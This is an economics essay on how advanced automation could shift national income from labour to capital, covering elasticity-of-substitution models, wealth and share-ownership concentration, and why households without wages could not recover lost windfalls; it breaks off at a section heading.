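# Wealth, Work and Access to Resources under Advanced Automation, with Lessons from the Post-Soviet Transition

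## Income from work, income from ownership and one-off wealth

People in a market economy pay for what they need with wages, income from property and payments from the state. Most working-age households depend mainly on wages. Advanced automation, meaning machines and software able to do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, would reduce or end their wage income. These households would then depend on what they owned and what their government paid them.

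Nobody knows whether or when that will happen. Some of the questions it raises are old, though: who owns a country's productive property, how much of the national income goes to the owners, and whether people who suddenly receive property manage to keep it. The former communist countries of Europe tested the last question in the 1990s, when their governments handed state property to whole populations.

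### Labour, capital and their shares of income

Labour is the work people do, for an employer or for themselves. Capital consists of things people have made and use to produce goods and services, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres, along with financial claims on them, such as company shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber shop. Trammell counts everything productive besides labour as capital, including land. Narrower definitions leave out land because people can build more barber shops but can make hardly any more land.

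Suppose a barbershop has $100,000 a year left after paying for shampoo and electricity. The barbers get $60,000 in wages and the owner of the chairs and premises keeps $40,000, so the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. Statisticians calculate these shares the same way for a whole country. This is harder for a barber who owns her own shop, because her income is partly pay and partly a return on the chairs, and statisticians have to decide how to split it. Different ways of splitting such income are one reason published labour shares disagree.

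The most familiar US figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Workers' compensation, including wages and employers' contributions to benefit plans, was 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947. The figure covers non-farm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and excludes government, non-profit bodies and owner-occupied housing. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

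The capital share is roughly what remains after labor's share. For non-farm business that is 47% (100 minus 53.0), but owners cannot spend all of it, since it also has to cover taxes on production and the replacement of worn-out equipment. Trammell puts the historical capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40%. Because the two figures differ in coverage and definition, the 47% does not show that the United States has left that range. The change over time in a single consistent series is better evidence than the level.

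### Income, wealth and the Gini coefficient

Income is what a person receives over a period, and wealth is what they own at a given moment, minus their debts. A nurse's salary is income, while her house, pension pot and savings, minus her mortgage, are wealth. If she stops working, her salary stops but she still owns the house. Wealth is a broader category than capital because it includes assets that produce nothing, such as cash kept under a mattress.

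One-off wealth, or a windfall, is an asset or sum that someone receives once, such as an inheritance, a lottery prize or a flat that the state signs over to its tenant. A wage comes every month, but nothing replaces a windfall after it is spent, sold for too little or lost to inflation.

Economists usually summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is the average gap between every pair of people, divided by twice the average amount per person. If three neighbours earn $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000, the gaps between them average $40,000 and their mean income is $60,000, so the Gini is 40 ÷ (2 × 60), or about 0.33. People with modest differences in pay can have very large differences in wealth. If the same three neighbours have wealth of $0, $60,000 and $240,000, the gaps average $160,000, the mean is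 $100,000 and the Gini is 0.8.

Wealth is also more unequal than income in the United States. Trammell gives a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The average gap between two Americans picked at random is therefore 84% of average income and 150% of average wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Income Ginis depend on what is counted as income. For example, the main estimates in the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* use cash income before tax and exclude benefits in kind, while after-tax figures are reported separately.

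Income inequality and wealth inequality need not move together. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), based on its three-yearly survey of household finances, shows that the median family's income rose by 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while average income fell by 6%. Incomes rose a little near the bottom and fell near the top, so income inequality narrowed slightly. Most families' wealth grew moderately over the same period, but the median net worth of the richest tenth rose by 31% to $3.6 million, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*.

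Other Federal Reserve data also show that wealth is concentrated at the top. The richest 1% of households owned 31.7% of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about $55 trillion, which CBS News compared to the combined holdings of the bottom 90%. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the latest figure was 32.5%, the highest since the records began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3%.

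### Who owns shares

Company shares are especially relevant to automation because firms would own most of the machines in an automated economy, and shareholders own the firms. Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the height of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

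Share wealth belongs to relatively few people. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of families in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey held shares in any form, including through funds and retirement accounts. The proportion with none rose from 42% in 2022 to 44% in 2025, even though share prices were strong over that period. Only 19% of families owned shares in individual companies directly. Among these families, the median holding was $30,000 but the average was $524,300, because a small group had very large portfolios.

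Share ownership is even more concentrated when measured by value. The wealthiest tenth of households own 88% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*. The bottom half owned 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to central bank data in FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The two-fifths of households in between own roughly a tenth. The 88% figure somewhat overstates how concentrated share ownership is overall, since many middle-income families own shares only through their pensions. Trammell nonetheless estimates a Gini for publicly traded shares well above 0.9.

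### Why so few households could live on what they own

Rough arithmetic shows how much households depend on work. Median household income was $83,730 in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. If savings earn 5% a year, a household would need about $1.67 million to receive that much without working. A household with $1 million in shares is wealthier than about four in five American families, on Liverance's figures, and at 5% it would receive $50,000 a year. The typical direct shareholder has $30,000 in shares, which would bring in $1,500 a year, perhaps a month's rent. For many families, the largest asset is a home, which saves them rent but brings in no cash.

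Retired people live partly on their assets, spending them down over twenty or thirty years while also drawing a state pension. A 30-year-old without a job could not do that for long. Higher returns would help, and Trammell expects interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times 5%. But even at 50% a year, a $30,000 portfolio would yield only $15,000. The 44% of families with no shares would receive nothing from the rise in share income.

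In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that comes with full robotics. They start from the problem that if AGI took most jobs, people who entered the transition with little saved would have no means of supporting themselves afterwards. Even if many well-paid jobs survived, a much larger share of income going to capital would tend to make incomes far more unequal, because capital ownership is much more unequal than pay.

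### What AI has changed so far

By the end of 2026 the strongest AI systems can write and test software, prove hard mathematical theorems, and work for long stretches as agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. But the effect on employment and pay that economists can measure so far is small. Firms have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and trust them before payrolls change.

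The labour share has fallen from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 (Popular Information) to 53.0% now. About ten of those eleven points had gone by the third quarter of 2025, when the share was 53.8% (Fortune, 2026), and the decline began more than two decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Readers may also see a lower figure of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, published before the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its data back to 2021. That revision is why the Bureau could call the later 53.0% a record low.

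The past year's fall is worth taking apart, because productivity alone does not account for it. The labour share is total pay divided by the value of output:

labour share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (price × quantity of output) = unit labour cost ÷ price

Unit labour cost, the pay that goes into one unit of output, rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hourly pay rose by 4.5% and productivity by 2.1%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports that the labour share fell by 1.6% of its own level over the same year, which is a little under one percentage point. For both figures to hold, the prices businesses received must have risen by about 4%, faster than unit labour cost. A fall in the labour share over twelve months can therefore reflect inflation as easily as machines replacing people, though this arithmetic does not identify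 the cause.

The labour market has slowed but not collapsed. Hours worked in non-farm business grew by 0.2% over the year, while output grew by 2.3%. Unemployment rose from 3.7% to 4.2% between the Federal Reserve's 2022 and 2025 surveys. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947. Mass replacement of workers would probably cause hours to fall and productivity to grow much faster than usual.

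Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the falling labour share mostly predate AI. According to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), he attributes them to a decade of automation, a pullback in hiring after firms overstaffed following the pandemic, and capital spending. This is one economist's view, and national totals could hide losses in particular occupations. Since Daco's causes include an older kind of automation, the long decline may still suggest what more capable machines would do.

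### A population that received property all at once

If wages did fail, one response would be to give everybody assets, but people might not keep assets they receive only once. Russia is the largest example of such a transfer. The Soviet state had owned nearly all the country's firms and most urban housing, and its citizens kept their savings mainly in cash and state bank deposits. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russians received vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state firms, and tenants could take ownership of their flats. Within the same few years, inflation wiped out most of their cash savings. What happened to the new assets and the old savings is evidence about how ordinary households keep or lose wealth, but not about automation, because Russian output was shrinking at the time and the firms that changed hands still needed their workers.

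## How automation could shift income from labour to capital

Whether shareholdings could replace wages depends partly on how much of national income goes to owners of capital. That portion has stayed within its historical range because machines needed people to run them and owners had to compete for those workers. Economists who expect automation to end this pattern use much the same formula as their critics, but they disagree about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour and how it would change once machines can do almost any job.

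### The capital share as a formula

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when workers become more expensive. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20% more, σ is 2. When σ is zero, firms can combine the two only in fixed proportions, like one bus with one driver.

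Economists build σ into the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which gives the output an economy can produce from its capital and labour. Robert Solow introduced it in 1956. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, use a version equivalent to this one:

Y = C × [π(aK)^ρ + (1 − π)(bL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is the quantity of capital and L is the quantity of labour. The letters a and b stand for how efficiently the economy uses capital and labour respectively, so an invention that makes every worker twice as productive doubles b. C scales the total. The weight π, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) is calculated from σ, and is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

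In a competitive market each unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output. Multiplying those earnings by K and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

capital share = π(aK)^ρ ÷ [π(aK)^ρ + (1 − π)(bL)^ρ]

Dividing this by the labour share leaves a shorter expression:

capital share ÷ labour share = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × (aK ÷ bL)^ρ

In an economy with a capital share of 35%, the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 35 ÷ 65, or 0.54. If capital per worker rises tenfold and technology stays the same, the effect on this ratio depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its original value and the capital share drops to about 5%. If σ is 2, ρ is ½, so the ratio grows by a factor of √10 and the capital share rises to about 63%. If σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the capital share stays at 35% however much capital accumulates. This special case is the Cobb-Douglas function,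 which was the standard choice for decades. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that this function excludes by construction any technology that benefits capital at labour's expense.

The same formula gives output, wages and the return on capital, here as multiples of their starting values:

| σ | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Income per unit of capital |
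|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 35% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 63% | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.56 |

When owners have ten times as many machines and σ is 0.5, each machine earns 98% less, so total capital income falls. When σ is 2, each machine earns only 44% less, so total capital income grows more than fivefold. Wages rise in every row.

### Why economists put the elasticity below 1

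Two teams have pooled the published estimates. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and puts the long-run US elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. In the worked example, those values would reduce the capital share to between 3% and 28%.

Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The simple average, 0.9, is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, but they attribute much of it to publication bias. Without such bias, imprecise estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low. Instead, less precise studies tend to report larger elasticities, which suggests that researchers leave small or negative results unpublished. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies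 that compare industries instead of countries, and that use the return on capital as well as wages, lowers it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. The teams disagree about the exact value, in good part because of their choices of method, but both reject an elasticity of 1.

Economic history also suggests that capital has needed workers, according to Trammell. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. Growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries. If capital had been able to do without workers, every improvement in machinery would have let capital multiply faster, and growth would have sped up.

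The capital share has long been steady, but this does not settle whether the elasticity is below 1, because an elasticity of exactly 1 would also keep the share steady. If the elasticity is below 1, shares stay steady only if labour-saving invention (b in the formula) keeps pace with capital accumulation. Trammell compares this to spending on left and right shoes, which moves together because people want them in pairs.

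If the elasticity is low, more capital per worker would have raised the American labour share, so something else must have caused its fall since 2000. Gechert and colleagues list explanations consistent with a low elasticity, including automation itself, offshoring and the growing dominance of large firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and from firms' markups over cost, which have little to do with productive machinery. It adds that trucks, software and office blocks may not add up to a single quantity called capital. If they don't, σ may have no stable value to estimate. Even if it has one, every estimate so far comes from economies in which machines needed operators, and those estimates may not hold once machines run without them.

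### The argument that full automation raises it

Trammell wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a response to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that capital accumulation tends to widen inequality indefinitely. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because his argument only holds if the elasticity is above 1, but that he will probably be right about the future.

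Trammell and Patel start with how capital accumulation corrects itself today. When an owner buys another machine, there are fewer workers per machine across the economy, so every owner's return falls a little and wages rise a little. If σ is below 1, the fall in returns outweighs the growth in the number of machines, and owners as a group receive a smaller share of income. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water is nearly free and the gains go to everybody else.

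Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and every good has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a close substitute, so production does not need labour. An owner who adds a robot then no longer has to find anyone to operate or repair it. The millionth robot is about as useful as the thousandth, so the return on capital stops falling towards zero. Robots can also make robots, so owners can expand the capital stock by reinvesting its output while the number of workers barely changes. Wages might stay high, but capital income would grow with the number of machines, and its share of total income would approach 100%.

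Governments might try to prevent this shift by steering inventors towards technology that needs workers. Trammell and Patel doubt that this would last, because as long as wages keep rising, a machine that fully replaces a worker becomes more profitable to build every year. Trammell is also unsure about part of his own argument, because new goods could slow growth driven by capital alone, though he thinks they are unlikely to do so permanently.

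The prediction that σ would rise concerns technology that no economy has yet used, so historical estimates cannot refute it. They do show how large the rise would have to be.

### A smaller share and a higher wage

The labour share is only one of two things that determine what workers earn:

average wage = output per worker × labour share

If output per worker doubles while the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, the average wage still rises by a third. In the last row of the table, wages rise by about 76% while the labour share falls from 65% to 37%.

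In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers wages only once it exceeds about 3. Between these values, wages rise, but capital owners' income rises faster. Above about 3, wages fall because extra AI mostly competes with workers for the other equipment that both use.

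Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) show in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that automation can also cut wages without any extreme elasticity, if it saves little money. When a firm hands a task to a machine, all the pay for that task moves to capital, whether the machine is 5% or 90% cheaper than the worker. Only the saving makes the economy richer. If the saving is small and new capital is slow to arrive, the machines become expensive to rent and workers lose more from the transfer than they gain from the extra output. Economists call this "so-so automation".

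The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues run to 2030 and start from a labour share of 60%. They attach no probabilities to them. In the most extreme of the three, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share is 45%. Total pay would then be about the same as without AI (1.32 × 45/60 ≈ 0.99), so nearly all the extra output would go to owners of capital. Wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs would be 11.5% lower than without AI, and wages in all other jobs 34% higher. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which would threaten those other jobs.

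### Korinek and Suh: a race between automation and capital

The most useful model of what happens as machines approach the ability to do everything is an earlier one, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). It breaks all work into very small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and are interchangeable with people in those tasks. Only people can do the tasks above it. Output needs all the tasks together, so the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1.

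While many tasks can still be done only by people, labour is scarce and wages rise, because workers concentrate on those tasks and have plenty of machine output to work with. Eventually too few such tasks remain to employ every worker usefully. Some workers then move into tasks that machines also do, where their pay cannot exceed the cost of the machine. From then on, labour and capital are perfect substitutes at the margin. The switch comes when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, in comparable units. This threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so even strong complementarity does not postpone the switch.

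In one modelled example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.2. As machines take over tasks, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level, peaking when a little over 80% of tasks are automated. It then falls back to its starting level by the time machines can do 91% of tasks. At that point, output is eleven times its starting level, and capital receives ten-elevenths of it.

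Capital accumulation works against this decline, since more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period and some tasks always remain, so output and wages rise indefinitely at about the pace of the last century. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years and five years respectively, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth is then about ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, a sudden wave of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

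Wages near full automation depend heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and unlimited capital, Korinek and Suh's formula puts the wage at 4 times its level without automation when machines can do half of all tasks, 100 times at 90%, and 10,000 times at 99%. At 100%, it falls back to its level without automation. Nobody expects a 10,000-fold rise, since capital is never unlimited, but the formula shows why economists who agree about nearly everything else can forecast opposite futures for workers.

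A fixed supply of minerals or land would worsen the outlook for wages, while machines that speed up research would raise the return on both labour and capital. Korinek and Suh also find that workers with rare, hard-to-automate skills could earn more and more as their numbers shrink and everyone else's pay falls.

### Restrepo: wages with a ceiling

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence already exists, so machines can do any job given enough computing power (compute). He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (his examples include energy production, logistics and science), and supplementary work, which need not (crafts, hospitality, design). He proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If people still did one of them, the amount of human work available would stay fixed while machine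 output grew, and the price of that work would rise until automating it became profitable.

After that, compute and people simply add together. Ignoring supplementary work, his result is:

output = A × (Q + H)

A worker earns the value of the output that could be produced with the compute needed to replace them. This wage is above zero because compute is costly and the worker saves some of it, but it does not rise as the economy grows. Supplementary work pays at most this much, since firms would automate it if it paid more. The labour share of income is at most H ÷ (Q + H), where H is the compute that machines would need to replicate all human work and Q is the quantity of compute. This limit goes to zero as compute accumulates.

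The decline in labour's share could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain can perform 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform 10^21 in early 2023. Eight billion brains could perform about 10^26 to 10^28. On those figures, the world's computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million before labour's share fell to half, which would take 16 to 23 years if capacity doubled annually. Ten more doublings would reduce the share to about 0.1%. Brains and chips are not really comparable in this way, and much human work surely needs less than a whole brain's worth of computing, so labour's share could fall sooner.

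Restrepo also proves that total wages would be higher after AGI than before it, while Korinek and Suh predict that wages would collapse. The results differ mostly because the models have different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute, and his workers could always go back to producing by themselves. Korinek and Suh's workers start out better paid because they already use machines for many tasks, and they lose that premium. In both models, the wage ends up equal to the cost of the machinery that could replace the worker. Korinek and Suh's comparison is more relevant to present-day employees.

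The path of wages during the transition depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If compute is the constraint, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the cost, and total wages rise smoothly, though pay in particular occupations may dip for a time. If software is the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as somebody discovers how, and a skilled worker's pay can drop suddenly when machines can do the last thing only that worker could do. One host of Empiricrafting, a podcast that discussed Restrepo's paper, put a 71% chance on real wages being higher a century after AGI than today. The other had no firm view because so much depends on the transition.

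### Tasks that stay bottlenecks

The main objection to this argument is that some tasks, which economists sometimes call weak links, may remain hard to automate for a very long time. Until they are automated, workers would keep their bargaining power. As machine-made goods become cheaper, people spend a larger fraction of their income on whatever still needs human work. This is the Baumol effect, and it helps explain why haircuts cost more relative to televisions than they once did.

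The strength of the weak-link effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, use 0.5. They note that Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume an even lower value in a separate 2026 paper, after working out what evidence on capital and labour implies for tasks. At 0.5, if the cost of renting machines stays constant and no new human tasks appear, capital keeps a fraction of an automated task's former income share equal to the square root of the task's new cost relative to its old cost. If the machine does the job for 64% of the old cost, capital keeps 80% of that share and the remaining human tasks recover 20%. If it does the job for 1% of the old cost, capital keeps only 10% and the remaining human tasks recover 90%, so very cheap automation of some tasks is good for the workers who do the rest.

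The labour share can still fall when there are weak links. The extreme scenario, in which it drops to 45% by 2030, already assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Each task that machines take over moves income to capital, and the Baumol effect then returns part of it. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms use accumulating data to automate, and the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, so the capital share tends to 100% even though tasks are complements.

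These long-run results assume that machines will eventually do every task, which a defender of weak links can dispute. Plumbing, elder care and surgery have proved much harder to automate than writing software. Restrepo argues, however, that the more labour earns from a task that remains a bottleneck, the greater the reward for automating it. The weak-links objection seems stronger as a claim about the next decade or two than as a claim about a permanent limit.

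### Services that people want from people

Some work might stay with humans because buyers care who does it. The economist Alex Imas has argued that if machines make goods plentiful, human attention and involvement will stay scarce and people will pay for them. Korinek and Suh examine a related possibility, what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society reserves for humans even though machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

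Restrepo doubts that the preference for human services is as strong as it sounds. He asks whether someone with anxiety would insist on a human therapist if they could have a system that knew them perfectly, never got tired and worked as well as the best therapists in the world. Trammell argues more generally that human athletes and musicians can keep their jobs under full automation, but that labour's share of income depends on whether buyers shift their spending towards the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful.

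Labour's share of income could depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between human services and machine-made goods, which measures how readily people switch between them when relative prices change. Suppose people spend 10% of their budgets on human services, and these then become 100 times more expensive relative to everything machines make. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending on human services rises to 53% of the budget, about the same as the labour share in American business today. If the elasticity is 2, it falls to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the true figure. People buy huge quantities of factory-made furniture and recorded music, but they also pay large sums for concert tickets. Income could matter as well as prices, since richer people may want a larger proportion of human services at any price.

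Even a strong preference for services provided by people would support labour income only through consumption. If an economy reinvests most of its output in machines, power stations and data centres, that spending doesn't pay for human services. For example, if owners reinvest 70% of output and people spend half of the rest on human services, labour's share is 15%. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi quotes Patel making the same point. Patel could not see why sports and restaurants would hold up a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would capture most of a star's energy. Human services could therefore provide many people with a wage and still leave nearly all income with owners. For people without assets, that wage might matter more than labour's share.

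### Whether the share stops short of 100%

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labour and will raise capital's share of income, but disputes that this share would therefore reach 100%. He argues that labour's share vanishes only if capital and labour become perfect substitutes, or if capital grows without limit relative to labour. The second condition holds only if one more machine returns more than investors require, however much capital accumulates.

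Investors need a return that covers the machine's loss of value plus a reward for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward at 3 to 5% a year. For AI hardware, he thinks the yearly loss of value might be 30%, mostly because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. Investors would then need a return of about 33%. If the return ever falls below that, accumulation stops and the capital share settles, perhaps at 50, 70 or 80%.

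If capital is worth 3.5 times annual output, as in Korinek and colleagues' model, and receives 35% of income, it earns 10% a year before depreciation. Even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, adding more of the same capital pushes that return down towards 3.5%, far too low for accumulation to continue indefinitely. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough, and machines must also become much more productive. If AI made each unit of capital five times as productive, the capital share would settle at about 53%, and at eight times it would settle at about 85%. Accumulation would continue indefinitely only if each unit became more than roughly 9.4 times as productive.

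Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not send labour's share to zero, but three replies weaken his criticism. First, perfect substitution may be less unusual than he suggests. In Korinek and Suh's model, it appears once machines can do enough tasks, even when the tasks are strong complements. Labour still earns something at that point, so whether its share falls to zero still depends on capital accumulation.

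The second concerns the 33% hurdle. Chips lose value quickly because better ones become available for the same money, so the progress that makes them obsolete also lets each year's investment buy more computing than the last. If that progress continues, the output from each dollar invested keeps rising and should eventually clear any fixed hurdle. Without it, chips would no longer become obsolete, and the hurdle would fall to the rate needed to cover physical wear and impatience, perhaps 8%.

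Third, returns in an economy without labour bottlenecks might be far above 33%. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an interview about estimates based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. According to these estimates, the physical economy could double roughly every year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. An economy growing that fast must earn well over 100% on its capital. The estimates do not establish whether returns would stay high once land, energy or materials ran short, and Albrecht's argument requires only one such limit, however distant. The dispute matters less for households than for theory. A capital share that stopped at 70 or 80% would be about double the historical range and would leave most people depending on a much smaller share of income than they now receive.

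### What would show that the shift has begun

A falling labour share is an unreliable sign of automation, because inflation, markups and housing can also lower it. The return on capital is more informative. With technology unchanged, doubling capital per worker would cut the return by about 63% if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) were 0.5, and by about 19% if it were 2. If capital per worker grew quickly for several years while returns held steady or rose, after allowing for markups, that would be evidence that machines needed fewer workers than before. A high return for a year or two is weaker evidence, since owners of scarce equipment earn more during any investment boom. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first and ordinary ones once enough of it exists.

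Another way to test Restrepo's model is to look at wages. If he is right, pay for a job that machines can do will fall along with the cost of the computing that replaces it. His model would fit the evidence if pay for translators or programmers fell in step with the price of running AI models, particularly if pay for jobs that AI cannot do rose at the same time.

The labour needed to produce capital deserves the closest attention, because Trammell and Patel's argument depends on machines making machines. If making chips, robots and power equipment took fewer and fewer hours of human work per unit, including hours in suppliers' factories, capital would be getting closer to reproducing itself. Trammell has discussed how to measure this in an interview with Forethought. A lasting rise in the growth rate would be a late confirmation, as would a turn in invention towards saving capital, since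 today's inventions mostly save labour.

None of these signs is clear yet. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects of AI on the labour market so far as muted, which they say could mean either that the effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. Data for 2026 can hardly distinguish the two possibilities, because almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027.

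## Who would own the capital, and whether early fortunes would last

If owners of capital received most of the national income, a household's living standard would depend on how much capital it held when wages declined and what it did with that capital afterwards. Unequal ownership of an asset makes incomes much more unequal only if the asset earns a lot. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects income inequality because carrots are a small part of the economy.

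Trammell and Patel also estimate that if everyone held the same mix of assets, American incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75, as capital's share of income approached 100%. They think the coefficient could settle nearer 0.95, because rich households own more of the assets likely to gain most. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Even 0.95 would be stable only if households all saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth.

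### How fortunes grow apart

A household that lives only on capital gets richer at a rate equal to its return multiplied by the fraction it reinvests:

wealth after t years = starting wealth × (1 + s × r)^t

Here r is the yearly return and s is the fraction reinvested. Suppose two households each have $100,000 and earn 10% a year on it. One saves 60% of its income, so its wealth grows by 6% a year. The other saves 90%, so its wealth grows by 9%. After 50 years the first has $1.84 million and the second has $7.44 million, about four times as much. At first the thrifty household spends $1,000 a year and the other spends $4,000. By year 50 both spend about $74,000, and after that the thrifty household spends more.

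Different returns have a similar effect:

| Fraction saved | Return | Wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | $1.04 million |
| 60% | 10% | $1.84 million |
| 90% | 8% | $3.23 million |
| 90% | 10% | $7.44 million |

In practice the same people tend to have both advantages. Nobody can live on $1,000 a year, so a household with $100,000 and no wage could not save 90% of its income, while one with $100 million easily could. Large investors also earn higher returns, partly because they can spread the cost of good advice over more money. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. The gap also grows faster when returns are high. If both households earned 50% a year, the thrifty one would be four times as rich after about 13 years.

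People who persistently save more than others end up with most of the wealth in the long run, largely regardless of why they save. In a 2026 podcast with Trammell and Imas, Patel mentions Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out his wealth as dividends and spend them, but prefers to let it compound.

Attitudes to risk would also affect who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to pass eventually to people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a repeated bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 20% of the bettor's wealth, and that wealth grows by about 2% a round on average over many rounds. Staking 50% each time shrinks it by about 3% a round, even though each bet is favourable on average. A bettor who stakes everything is ruined by the first loss.

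### Why lost wealth could not be earned back

Wages now limit this process in two ways. First, capital accumulation across the economy has tended to raise wages and lower returns, which has partly offset the gains of the richest savers. Second, a household that loses all its wealth still earns a wage and can save again. A worker with no wealth who earns $60,000 a year, saves a tenth of it and gets a 5% return will have about $400,000 after 30 years.

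A household with no capital, wage or other income has nothing to invest, so it cannot build wealth at any rate of return. Trammell and Patel note that heirs have periodically squandered family fortunes, which has been one important limit on how long they lasted. In an automated economy, they write, a splurge would be "essentially impossible for the splurger or his heirs ever to recover from".

Suppose someone receives shares worth $10,000 and sells them to pay for a holiday. If that person saves $6,000 a year from wages, replacing the money takes 20 months. Someone without wages loses the shares for good, along with their future returns. At 10% a year, fully reinvested, the shares would be worth about $1.17 million after 50 years. The permanence of this loss is the main theoretical reason to care whether people keep one-off wealth. Almost all the evidence on how people recover from losing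 a windfall comes from economies with jobs, so it probably understates how serious such losses would be under full automation.

Albrecht's criticism would soften this conclusion. If capital accumulation stopped while workers still earned at least a fifth of national income, people could recover by saving from their wages, though more slowly than now.

### Two earlier versions of the argument

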